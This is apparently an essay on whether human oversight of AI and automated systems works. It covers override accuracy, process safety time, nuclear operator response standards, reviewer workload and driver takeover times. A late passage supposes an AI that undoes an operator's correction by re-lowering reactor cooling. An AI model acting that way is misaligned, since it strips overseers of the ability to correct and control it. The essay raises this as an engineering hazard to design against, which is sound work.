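Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, a, gives the change in accuracy from oversight, (1 − a)d − af. Oversight raises accuracy only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − a)d is greater than af. The table applies this to 10,000 decisions reviewed by an overseer who catches half of the AI's errors.

| AI accuracy (a) | Errors corrected (d) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Errors removed | Errors added | Joint accuracy |
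|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 250 | 475 | 0.9275 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 250 | 95 | 0.9655 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 300 | 0.7700 |

An AI that is 95% accurate produces 19 correct outputs for every error, so an overseer who wrongly overrides just one correct output in 20 introduces more errors than they catch. The same overseer greatly improves the decisions of an AI that is right 60% of the time. For oversight to improve decisions overall, d must be more than a/(1 − a) times as large as f. The required ratio is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. Bainbridge made the same point without the numbers when she argued that people struggle to check a machine that is better than they are.

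Being more accurate than the AI alone is also not enough to justify using the AI. If the doctor would be right 85% of the time working alone, but the doctor and the AI together are right 77% of the time, that is a reason to stop using the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same condition by counting correct and wrong overrides, and draw several consequences from it. When the AI is 90% accurate, an overseer who overrides more than 20% of its outputs always lowers accuracy, because only 10% of the outputs are wrong and so most of the overrides must replace correct ones. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones has equal values of d and f. If the AI is right more than half the time, any override by such an overseer lowers expected accuracy.

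In a small trial, an overseer can outperform the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven out of ten decisions right and the overseer overrides three at random, the overseer has about an 18% chance of beating the AI. An organisation that tests its overseers on ten cases may therefore mistake luck for skill.

Telling overseers to be more suspicious will probably raise both d and f. To raise d without raising f, they need better evidence or more skill. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell when its advice is good. The preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list suggest why d can be low. The overseer needs to have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have an intervention that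 works in the circumstances. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer corrects only 59% of errors.

Real overseers can fail to meet the condition. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect deception reached 76% accuracy with help from a model that was 90% accurate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and with 10% of its correct outputs. At those rates, if every disagreement had led to an override that either fixed an error or introduced one, the experts would have improved accuracy only if the AI was less than about 81% accurate.

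### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is rarely right for a safety-related system. Let M be the loss from a missed error and N the loss from a needless override. Oversight then reduces the expected loss if (1 − a)dM is greater than afN.

Suppose an AI system clears batches of vaccine for release, and 95% of the batches it clears are good. An overseer with the rates in the first row of the table can discard cleared batches. Releasing a spoiled batch does 100 times as much harm as discarding a good one. Without the overseer, 10,000 cleared batches include 500 spoiled ones, which do as much harm as discarding 50,000 good batches. With the overseer, 250 spoiled batches are released and 475 good ones are discarded, which together do as much harm as discarding 25,475 good batches. The overseer lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.75% but cuts the harm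 almost in half. At these rates, oversight reduces total harm whenever a missed error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a needless override.

Oversight can be better than nothing and still be a bad plan, as it is here. Discarding every batch would waste 9,500 good ones, which costs much less than the 25,475 lost with oversight. At these costs, a batch is worth discarding if it has more than about a 1% chance of being spoiled, and the average cleared batch has a 5% chance. The manufacturer should improve the AI or test the batches, so that the overseer has some way to tell which ones are safe.

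How much harm each kind of mistake does depends on what the AI has recommended. Suppose the AI also rejects batches, again with 95% accuracy, and the overseer can release them. Out of 10,000 rejections, an overseer with the same rates would save 250 good batches and release 475 spoiled ones. A needless override is the more harmful mistake here, so oversight makes matters far worse. Engineers should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of output. In this example, the overseer should be able to discard a batch that the AI clears but not to release one that it rejects, at least without further tests.

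In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to defer more to wrong AI advice when more was at stake, although the trend was not conclusive. If this holds elsewhere, d falls just when corrections matter most. Participants who took longer to decide rejected more wrong advice, but also more good advice. More time may therefore raise both d and f, and how much it helps depends on what the overseer can learn in that time.

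One of the model's simplifying assumptions is that there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. A pharmacist who rejects a wrong dose, however, could replace it with another wrong dose. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which applies the same accounting to software that overrules a vote, counts such replacements as overrides that leave accuracy unchanged. But one wrong dose can be much worse than another.

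The model also treats a, d and f as fixed averages, but they vary with the case and the overseer, and d may be lowest for the AI's most dangerous errors. Testing the doctor on ordinary scans is not a safe way to estimate d, because the scans that the AI gets wrong may also be hard for doctors. The calculation leaves out legitimacy, the cost of the overseer's time, and any effect of oversight on the AI's developers, who might test less carefully if they expect a person to catch their mistakes.

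Finally, the model assumes that corrections come in time. A correction that arrives after the harm counts as a missed error, but a needless shutdown of a production line costs money whenever it happens. In the second row of the table, the overseer raises accuracy from 95% to 96.55%. If 70% of the corrections come too late and the needless overrides still take effect, d falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and joint accuracy drops to 94.8%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

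## How safety engineers calculate whether a person has enough time

Before a safety-related system goes into use, engineers check whether a person could stop an accident in time. They compare the time required with the time available:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect + margin ≤ time available

The margin is a reserve for delays that nobody has timed.

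Suppose an AI system runs a chemical reactor and lowers the flow of cooling water to save energy. The reaction gives off heat, and after 15 minutes the mixture is too hot for any amount of cooling to prevent an explosion. A temperature alarm alerts the operator, who has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and restore the flow. The extra water then needs a few minutes to cool the mixture.

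| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the AI lowered the flow |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 4 | 4 |
| The operator diagnoses the problem | 5 | 9 |
| The operator decides what to do | 2 | 11 |
| The operator restores the flow | 2 | 13 |
| The cooling takes effect | 3 | 16 |

The operator restores the flow 2 minutes before the deadline but still fails, because the cooling takes effect 1 minute after the deadline. Working faster could shorten only 9 of the 16 minutes, because the other 7 depend on the alarm and the water.

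Some engineers set the deadline at the last moment when an action would still work, which in this reactor is 12 minutes. That deadline already allows for the 3 minutes of lag, so they must not count the lag again.

If the alarm sounded a minute earlier, the total would be exactly 15 minutes, but that still would not be good enough. Response times vary, so if 15 minutes is the average, roughly half of all attempts will take longer. The inequality therefore needs a margin, and much of the disagreement among engineers is about its size.

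### Process safety time

The time available depends on the plant, not on the person. Engineers in oil refining and chemicals call it process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the distance to danger by the speed of approach:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

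This calculation has been applied to a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. One of its compressors normally discharges gas at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the compressor's limit is 120°C. If the gas warmed by 4 degrees a minute, the operator would have 10 minutes between the alarm and the limit.

Temperatures in a real plant rarely rise so steadily, so Akintoye and Harrow also built a computer simulation. They closed the valve that supplies refrigerant and watched the gas warm up, then did similar tests for rising pressure in a column and falling liquid at its base. In all three cases the operator had far less than 20 to 30 minutes, the minimum for a safety alarm that they took from a 2007 guide by EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three alarms could count as effective protection.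 (The guide has changed since then. EEMUA (2024) published a fourth edition.)

Engineers do not all measure the available time from the same point. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, measures it from when the process or its control system fails. Akintoye and Harrow quote that definition, but their formula measures from the alarm. In the AI reactor, the first method gives 15 minutes and the second gives 11. An engineer who confused them might conclude that the 12 minutes of work after the alarm fit comfortably into 15, when only 11 are available.

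Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that writes IEC 61511, discussed this confusion in a January 2025 podcast by Kenexis, the safety consultancy he runs. His example is also a reactor that loses its cooling. When the pump fails, the water keeps moving for a while. The reactor then takes time to warm up, and the heat takes more time to get through the sleeve that protects the thermometer. Minutes can pass before a safety system has anything to react to, and they all count towards process safety time.

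The committee therefore plans to use a different term, "maximum equipment response time", in the clause on how fast a safety system must act. This time is counted from when the thermometer reaches the temperature that triggers the system. According to the podcast's written summary, the committee is "retiring" process safety time, but in the recording Marszal says that the term will stay because so many people use it. In early 2026 the change was still only a plan. Marszal had hoped for a new edition that year, but the documents that IEC (2026) published in February contain the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment.

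### How many minutes an operator needs

The new term covers equipment, and human operators need their own limit. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a conference paper from a process safety consultancy, proposes one. (An IPL, or independent protection layer, is a safeguard that works even if the others fail.) The limit, called the maximum allowable response time, runs from when the measured value reaches the alarm setting until it is too late to prevent the accident. The operator must detect the problem, decide what to do and respond within that time.

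Bridges and colleagues want this limit to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. They also usually want it to be no more than half the process safety time. Marszal sees no need for safety equipment to respond within half the available time, as long as it is fast enough. Both views are reasonable, because a valve closes at nearly the same speed every time (about an inch per second, by Marszal's rule of thumb), while people's response times vary more.

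Bridges and colleagues typically allow 10 minutes for the decision alone, or 5 if the process is simple and needs little diagnosis. They base the 10 minutes on estimates that the reliability specialist Alan Swain published in 1983 for nuclear control rooms. Swain estimated that a worker has a 90% chance of diagnosing the problem correctly with at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance with 40 minutes.

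Engineers also still have to add up all the time a person needs, even when the time available meets a minimum. The operator of the AI reactor has 11 minutes after the alarm, which meets even the stricter 10-minute minimum, but needs 12.

Having enough time is partly a matter of degree, because time also affects how well people work. Bridges and colleagues adapted error-rate multipliers from a method that American nuclear analysts use. If operators have only about two-thirds of the usual time, their error rate is ten times the usual rate. If they have more than twice the usual time, and more than 20 minutes, it falls to between a half and a tenth of the usual rate.

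The best evidence comes from timing real operators. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. No operator failed in any of the 98 drills, which covered 12 alarms. Operators took 2.2 to 7 minutes on average, depending on the alarm, and had 10 to 30 minutes available.

That is encouraging, but the companies tested some alarms only five times. Operators who fail one time in five would still pass five drills in a row about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate for a single alarm is below one in ten, a company would need 29 drills without a failure. Bridges and colleagues reply that the responses are similar enough for a company to pool its results, which is plausible for routine alarms. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm,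 because somebody handed them a card.

### The British regulator's two classes of alarm

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm function is the whole chain from the sensor and the alarm to the operator and the valve or switch that the operator uses.

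A low integrity alarm function reduces the risk by a factor of up to 10. If it works nine times out of ten, for example, a tenth of the dangerous situations get past it. The company has to manage such an alarm more strictly than an ordinary one, with extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

An alarm function that reduces the risk by a factor of more than 10 has to meet IEC 61511 as a full safety system that includes the operator. According to EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, the function's design must meet at least the requirements for safety integrity level 1, the lowest of the standard reliability grades for safety systems.

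The boundary is at 10 because human reliability typically limits risk reduction to roughly that factor. In a table of reliability figures, HSE puts the typical failure rate for an operator's action at 1 in 10, and the best at 1 in 100. Suppose an operator fails 1 time in 10 and the alarm equipment fails 1 time in 50. The function works only if both work, which happens in 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2%, of cases. It fails in the other 11.8%, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 8.5. Even with perfect equipment, the factor could not exceed 10. A company that claims more needs evidence that its operators are unusually reliable, which is much harder to provide when they have little time to act.

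In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, HSE also asks companies to set alarm levels so that operators have sufficient time for a defined response before the situation gets worse. The IET's requirement leaves the response undefined, but a response must be written down before anyone can time it.

### Nuclear power and the 30-minute rule

Nuclear engineers have had a standard for operators' response times since 1984, published by the American Nuclear Society as ANSI/ANS-58.8. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) uses minimum time intervals to help designers determine whether they may leave an action to an operator or must automate it. If a designer can't give the operator at least the minimum interval, the safety analysis must not rely on the operator for that action.

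According to the standard's description on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue, these intervals are minimum values for the plant's design and should not be used to set action times in procedures or training. They do not predict how fast people work, and a capable crew should usually be faster.

The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a wider scope, covering how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

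Many nuclear engineers also know a simpler 30-minute rule. A safety analysis can't count on anything an operator does in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then. The rule's origin is hard to trace, and it is best understood as a cautious design convention, since trained crews can do many simple jobs much faster. Nobody can shorten the 30 minutes with an optimistic estimate, but the rule doesn't show whether that is enough time for a difficult job.

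The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't treat half an hour as a fixed limit. Its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) allows plants to use times from sources other than the ANS standard if they base those times on analyses that take human performance into account. The notice also quotes the 1984 edition of the standard, which lets a plant rely on an operator only where one mistake in a single manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements.

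### Feasible and reliable actions

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables for both safety equipment and its backups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to separate safety equipment from its backups with distance or fire barriers. Some plants relied instead on operators to go to the equipment during a fire and work it by hand, so the NRC needed criteria for judging whether these manual actions were an adequate substitute for separation. It published them in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), also known as NUREG-1852.

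The guide distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if people can complete it within the time available, even if a crew succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The same distinction applies to AI. A company that films one employee stopping its AI system in time has shown that an override is feasible, but the public also needs to know whether it is reliable.

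To show feasibility, a plant stages a timed demonstration with a randomly chosen crew. The NRC wants it to be as realistic as safety allows:

- The crew must detect the simulated fire and diagnose the problem from the instruments.
- People start from where they would normally be, which may be the far side of the plant.
- They fetch their own tools from the usual places, and wear breathing apparatus if they might need it in a real fire.
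- The plant must not pick the crew that trained most recently, or loosen a stiff valve beforehand.

If a crew fails, the action is not feasible as planned. The plant can then change the plan, for instance by using more people, or build the barrier after all. If its estimate of the available time was very cautious, it can also try to show that the crew has more time.

Even a good demonstration leaves out problems that a real crew may face, such as a smoke-filled corridor, a locked door or a broken radio. The NRC therefore wants extra time to allow for such problems, for differences between people, and for recovering from a mistake. In 2004 it asked six experts how much time to add. They found almost no measurements they could use to answer. The only candidate was the 1994 ANS standard, but the NRC judged that the relevant data were limited, too broad, probably too cautious for most of these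 jobs, and without a clear enough technical basis.

The experts therefore worked through examples. In one, a fire threatens to open relief valves that would let cooling water escape from the reactor, and an operator has to pull the fuses that control them. The timeline has four points:

1. The crew gets the first sign of a fire, which starts the clock.
2. After 5 minutes, the crew has confirmed and located the fire.
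3. After 9 minutes, the operator has received instructions, walked to the cabinet, pulled the fuses and reported back, at about a minute for each step.
4. After 20 minutes, it is too late.

The demonstrated time is 9 minutes and 20 are available, so the action is feasible. When the experts estimated privately how much to add for a real fire, their answers ranged from 1 minute to 30. After a discussion, five of the six settled on adding 9 to 12 minutes, which roughly doubles the demonstrated time, and the other settled on adding 18. Doubling gives a total of 18 minutes, which is within the 20 available, so the action also counts as reliable.

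In a longer example, two operators realigned a cooling system from several rooms, which took 24 minutes in the demonstration. The experts' totals for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, in which some valves had already closed by themselves, the starting figure was 32 minutes and the experts' totals ranged from 43 to 60. The panel agreed on a factor of at least 2.

This factor is based on expert judgement rather than measurement. The experts' estimates converged after they heard each other's reasons, but they may have corrected mistakes or simply influenced one another. The NRC wanted the number for a regulation that it later abandoned, and it warns that a factor of 2 is not always necessary and is not the only method. However, some evidence supports a large margin. In an extreme case, people estimated that a complicated job would take 30 minutes, but it took nearly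 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. A plant that doubled the estimate without timing anybody would have allowed nearly 30 minutes too little.

For the AI reactor, the operator's own work takes 9 minutes, the same as in the fuse example. Applying the factor doubles this to 18 minutes. Adding 4 minutes for the alarm and 3 for the lag brings the total to 25 minutes, but the plant has only 15.

### A design change that cut the operators' time

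The 1997 notice describes what can happen when nobody does this work properly. If a pipe broke at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, emergency pumps would cool the reactor core with water from a large storage tank. Operators had to switch the system to recirculating water before the tank ran dry. The switchover was partly automatic, but operators still had to take more than ten manual actions after the tank's low-water alarm.

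In March 1996 the company changed its emergency procedures for the second of the plant's two units. The new switchover gave operators less time and in some cases interrupted the flow of water to the core. For a small pipe break, the company assumed operators would have 11.3 minutes.

NRC inspectors found in 1997 that the company lacked adequate evidence for the shorter time in the worst case, in which a valve between the tank and the pumps fails to close automatically. The procedures included extra steps for this failure, but the plant's training simulator could not reproduce it, so the company had tested its crews without those steps. Its analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes. NRC concluded that the operators might not have had enough time.

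A company could easily do the same with an AI system by timing its overseers on the faults its simulator can produce and assuming they would respond just as quickly to other faults.

Tests at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota in 1995 showed that an emergency pipe could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The company planned for operators to shut off less important equipment. To give them enough time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would survive for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action, partly because the company had never evaluated that assumption in its safety analysis.

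### One reviewer, many decisions

So far, the operator has had one problem to handle, but an overseer who reviews an AI system's decisions may face hundreds. The calculation is then about workload. If the system makes 200 decisions an hour and one person reviews them all, that person has 3,600 seconds ÷ 200 = 18 seconds for each decision. If a proper review takes 3 minutes, 200 decisions need 600 minutes of work every hour, which requires ten reviewers.

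An alarm flood is when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. Two hundred decisions an hour is about 33 in ten minutes. Approving a routine decision may well be easier than handling an alarm, but in the study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, people who had about 15 seconds for each AI-graded test answer found it frustrating and ineffective to check them all.

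Ten reviewers is also an underestimate, because they would have to work every minute of the hour. If decisions arrive irregularly, a backlog will form and tend to grow. If reviewers spend 80% of their time on reviews, the company needs 13 of them (10 / 0.8 = 12.5, rounded up). Time in the queue also counts, so a decision that waits 10 minutes for a 3-minute review needs 13 minutes in all.

More reviewers can shorten the queue but not the time each review takes. If a decision takes effect after one minute and a review takes three, every review will finish too late, even with a thousand reviewers. The company would have to delay when decisions take effect or find a faster way to check them.

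It could also review only some of the decisions. One person has time for 20 three-minute reviews an hour, a tenth of the total. That may be enough if somebody can tell beforehand which tenth is dangerous. If the reviewer picks decisions at random, they will miss about nine in ten of the dangerous ones, although over several weeks they may learn how often the AI goes wrong.

### Where AI systems may not fit the calculation

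These methods were made for pumps, valves and fires, and engineers start from a list of things that can go wrong. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault. An AI system that has learned its behaviour from data can do things its designers never listed, so under this rule its overseer may often get no credit.

Engineers can get around part of this problem by listing effects instead of causes. A reactor with too little cooling overheats in the same way whether a pump failed or an AI lowered the flow, and the operator's response may be the same. Combinations of errors are harder to analyze. Each error alone might leave the operator 15 minutes to respond, while several together might leave only 5. If an AI controls 20 settings, and each can be too low, normal or too high, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Engineers can't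 simulate them all, but they can limit how many settings the AI may change at once.

An AI can also reduce the time available without making any obvious mistake. Suppose it runs the para-xylene plant harder to increase output, so that after a fault the compressor's gas would warm by 8 degrees a minute instead of 4. The alarm still sounds at 80°C and the limit is still 120°C, but the operator has 5 minutes instead of 10. Engineers should therefore calculate the time for the worst conditions the AI is allowed to create, much as the NRC wants plants to assume the least favourable moment for a fire to damage equipment.

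Detecting an error can also take a very long time. An alarm sounds when a measured value crosses a limit, but plausible bad advice may not change any measured value until somebody follows it, so the overseer has to notice the error unaided. Bridges and colleagues point out that if operators discover problems on rounds every four hours, the detection time is at least four hours.

The alarm may not be independent of the AI, either. If both use the same thermometer and it sticks at a low reading, the AI will reduce the reactor's cooling and the alarm will stay silent. Bridges and colleagues already don't count an alarm as a separate layer of protection if it runs on a control system they have counted as a layer, and the same rule makes sense for AI.

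Timed demonstrations also go out of date. The NRC wants crews to repeat the complicated ones, partly to check that nothing in the plant has changed. A new version of an AI model is such a change, even if the control panel looks the same. A company that updates its model every month but tests its operators once a year will usually rely on times it measured with an older version.

IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, offers little help so far. Its third edition, unlike the second, makes some provision for machine learning but does not go into detail, according to a November 2025 article by the consultancy Gofore. In the author's view, the subject is still far from mature.

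Finally, an AI system may undo the operator's correction. In the NRC's examples, operators pull fuses and breakers so that the equipment stays as they left it. An AI that is still running the reactor could lower the cooling again a minute after the operator restores it. The operator therefore also has to disconnect the AI, and the total has to include the time this takes. If disconnecting the AI delays restoring the flow by another minute, the total rises to 17 minutes and the operator is 2 minutes late.

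## Experiments on how long people need to take over from automation

Some cars can drive themselves in certain conditions but need a person to take over in others. Unlike the NRC's fire experts, researchers on automated driving have thousands of measurements of how quickly people take over.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Fifty-seven people sat in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour while they played a memory game. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A crash blocked the lane about 194 metres ahead, 7 seconds away at that speed. The participant had to stop playing, take control and pass the crash. Each participant did this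 nine times, with varying amounts of traffic and game difficulty.

Takeover time is the time between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. Many researchers count an input as conscious if it turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget was 7 seconds, so a driver who first braked after 3 seconds had 4 seconds left to avoid the crash. Takeover time is only part of the time required, because the car still has to slow down or change lanes after the driver's first input.

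### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, with means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Those figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each of the 520 cases is the average for a group of people in one experimental condition, so individual drivers could be faster than 0.69 seconds or slower than 19.79. The slowest group wasn't in danger. Its members had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

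The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The data come from *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019), which used road tests in California between 2014 and 2017. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's mostly simulated studies. But the road tests used test drivers whose job was to watch the car, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a customer who is reading the news would take over.

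The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, from traffic to fatigue. Zhang and colleagues measured several by comparing groups within the same study. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at a screen without holding it added 0.29 seconds. People were a second faster the second time they took over. Age had no consistent effect. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision.

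People also took longer to take over when they had a longer time budget, by 1.35 seconds on average. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Takeover time therefore depends partly on what drivers choose to do, and a short time can indicate a worse takeover. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers with less time reacted faster but handled the car more roughly.

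The time drivers need to take over from automation varies widely when nothing is urgent. The engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in these conditions, sometimes while the drivers were reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for that range and not just for the average.

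### Why the average makes a bad time budget

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, which raises the mean takeover time above that of a typical driver.

Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.45 seconds, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for positive quantities with a long tail of high values. Half the drivers then respond within 2.4 seconds. The mean is 1.13 times this median, which is realistic because Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.12 in the studies that reported both. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 such drivers if they also need 2 seconds after their first input to avoid an obstacle.

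| Time budget (seconds) | Drivers who haven't steered or braked in time | Drivers who can't avoid the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 401 | 992 |
| 5 | 71 | 328 |
| 7 | 16 | 71 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time is too short for nearly all drivers, because it leaves almost no time for the manoeuvre. Even if no manoeuvre were needed, it would be too short for 40% of drivers.

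The skew matters most at the longer time budgets. With the skewed distribution, 16 drivers in 1,000 need more than 7 seconds to respond. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would predict fewer than 2, so an engineer who assumed one would underestimate these failures about tenfold.

The table holds takeover times fixed, but real drivers hurry when they have less time, so some of the drivers in the first rows who are shown as too late would take over in time. Hurrying has limits, though. In an experiment by Mok and colleagues, few drivers given 2 seconds got past a hazard safely, and those given 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

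### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

A driver can grab the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. In an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from another task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check a mirror.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long it takes to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. The participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at video lengths of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

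The task was partly a test of memory, and a driver doesn't need to know the speed of all six cars to stop safely. Their speed matters more when the driver is changing lanes, because a car 30 metres behind may be falling back or about to overtake.

Drivers also need time to find hidden hazards. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along. SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over* describes a similar experiment in which participants played a computer game until the car asked them to take over. Those with 4 seconds' warning looked at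 29% of the hidden hazards, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%.

Steering takes longest to recover. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a simulator. The automation switched off either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both conditions, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. After the first 10 seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the switch-off had been predictable.

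| What the driver has achieved | Approximate time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Looked up from another task | 0.5 |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 |
| Checked a mirror | 3 |
| Learned where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 |
| Detects hidden hazards as well as a driver who never gave up control | at least 8 |
| Judged the relative speeds of those cars | 20 or more |
| Stabilised the car's position in its lane | 35 to 40 |

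These times come from different experiments, so they don't track any one driver, but they suggest that the average takeover, at 2.72 seconds, happens before most drivers know much about the traffic around them. Pressing a button to take over is even weaker evidence that a driver is in control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took another 3.9 seconds on average to regain control after pressing it, and in one case 21.2 seconds.

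Drivers may not realise that they have taken over badly. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) told 40 drivers to stay in their lane, then had the automation give up control of a simulated car on a bend with no advance warning. In 69% of cases the car left the lane unintentionally. The average maximum drift was about 0.9 metres at 55 miles per hour and 2 metres at 65. Yet all but one of the drivers described the takeover as successful, and half hadn't noticed the visual warning. A company that judges its takeover system by asking drivers how they did could therefore miss most of the failures.

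### Whether people can have too much time

Understanding takes a long time, but Liang and colleagues argue in a 2026 review that a larger time budget helps only up to a point. They describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget rises above the takeover time, peak, and then decline slowly as the budget becomes unnecessarily long.

The curve is a hypothesis that has yet to be measured. Liang and colleagues expect the decline after the peak to be mostly in comfort and efficiency, and think safety stays high. But a driver who sees no reason for a request may take it for a false alarm and go back to a film. One experiment gave drivers two warnings, the first to prepare and the second to act. Drivers paid more attention to their other task when the warnings were 9 seconds apart instead of 7. In another study, however, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

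The inverted U may not apply to other kinds of oversight. Bridges and colleagues use multipliers for plant operators in which extra time only reduces errors. An operator who hears an alarm usually has a measurement to look at, whereas a driver who gets an early takeover request may see an empty road.

Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget that gives each driver a suitable amount of time:

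time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from factors such as the traffic, where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. The review calculated the buffer by subtracting average takeover times from the budgets that earlier researchers had recommended, which left 6 seconds on average. In the 2025 experiment, the benefits levelled off at a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Drivers wanted slightly more, so Liang and colleagues suggest adding 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. A driver who is predicted to need 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one who is predicted to need 5 would get 10.30.

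The evidence for a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds is weaker than it looks. Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so only those who took over within 1 or 2 seconds had a buffer that long. They may have done better because they were more skilled or had less traffic to deal with, and not because of the buffer. The experiment also couldn't show whether longer budgets do any harm.

At its boundary, the rule oddly gives 9.35 seconds to a driver who needs 3.0 but only 8.40 to one who needs 3.1. Its predictions were 13% closer to the budgets drivers said they wanted than a fixed 7 seconds was. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might have done nearly as well. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget.

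Adding a buffer is still sensible, since drivers need time to act after taking over. The harder problem is detecting the hazard early enough. At 100 kilometres per hour, giving the driver 10 seconds means detecting it 278 metres away. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, in line with UN vehicle regulations. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, however, two real cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane, which might be just enough time for a distracted driver to look up.

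### Pilots and people who use AI advice

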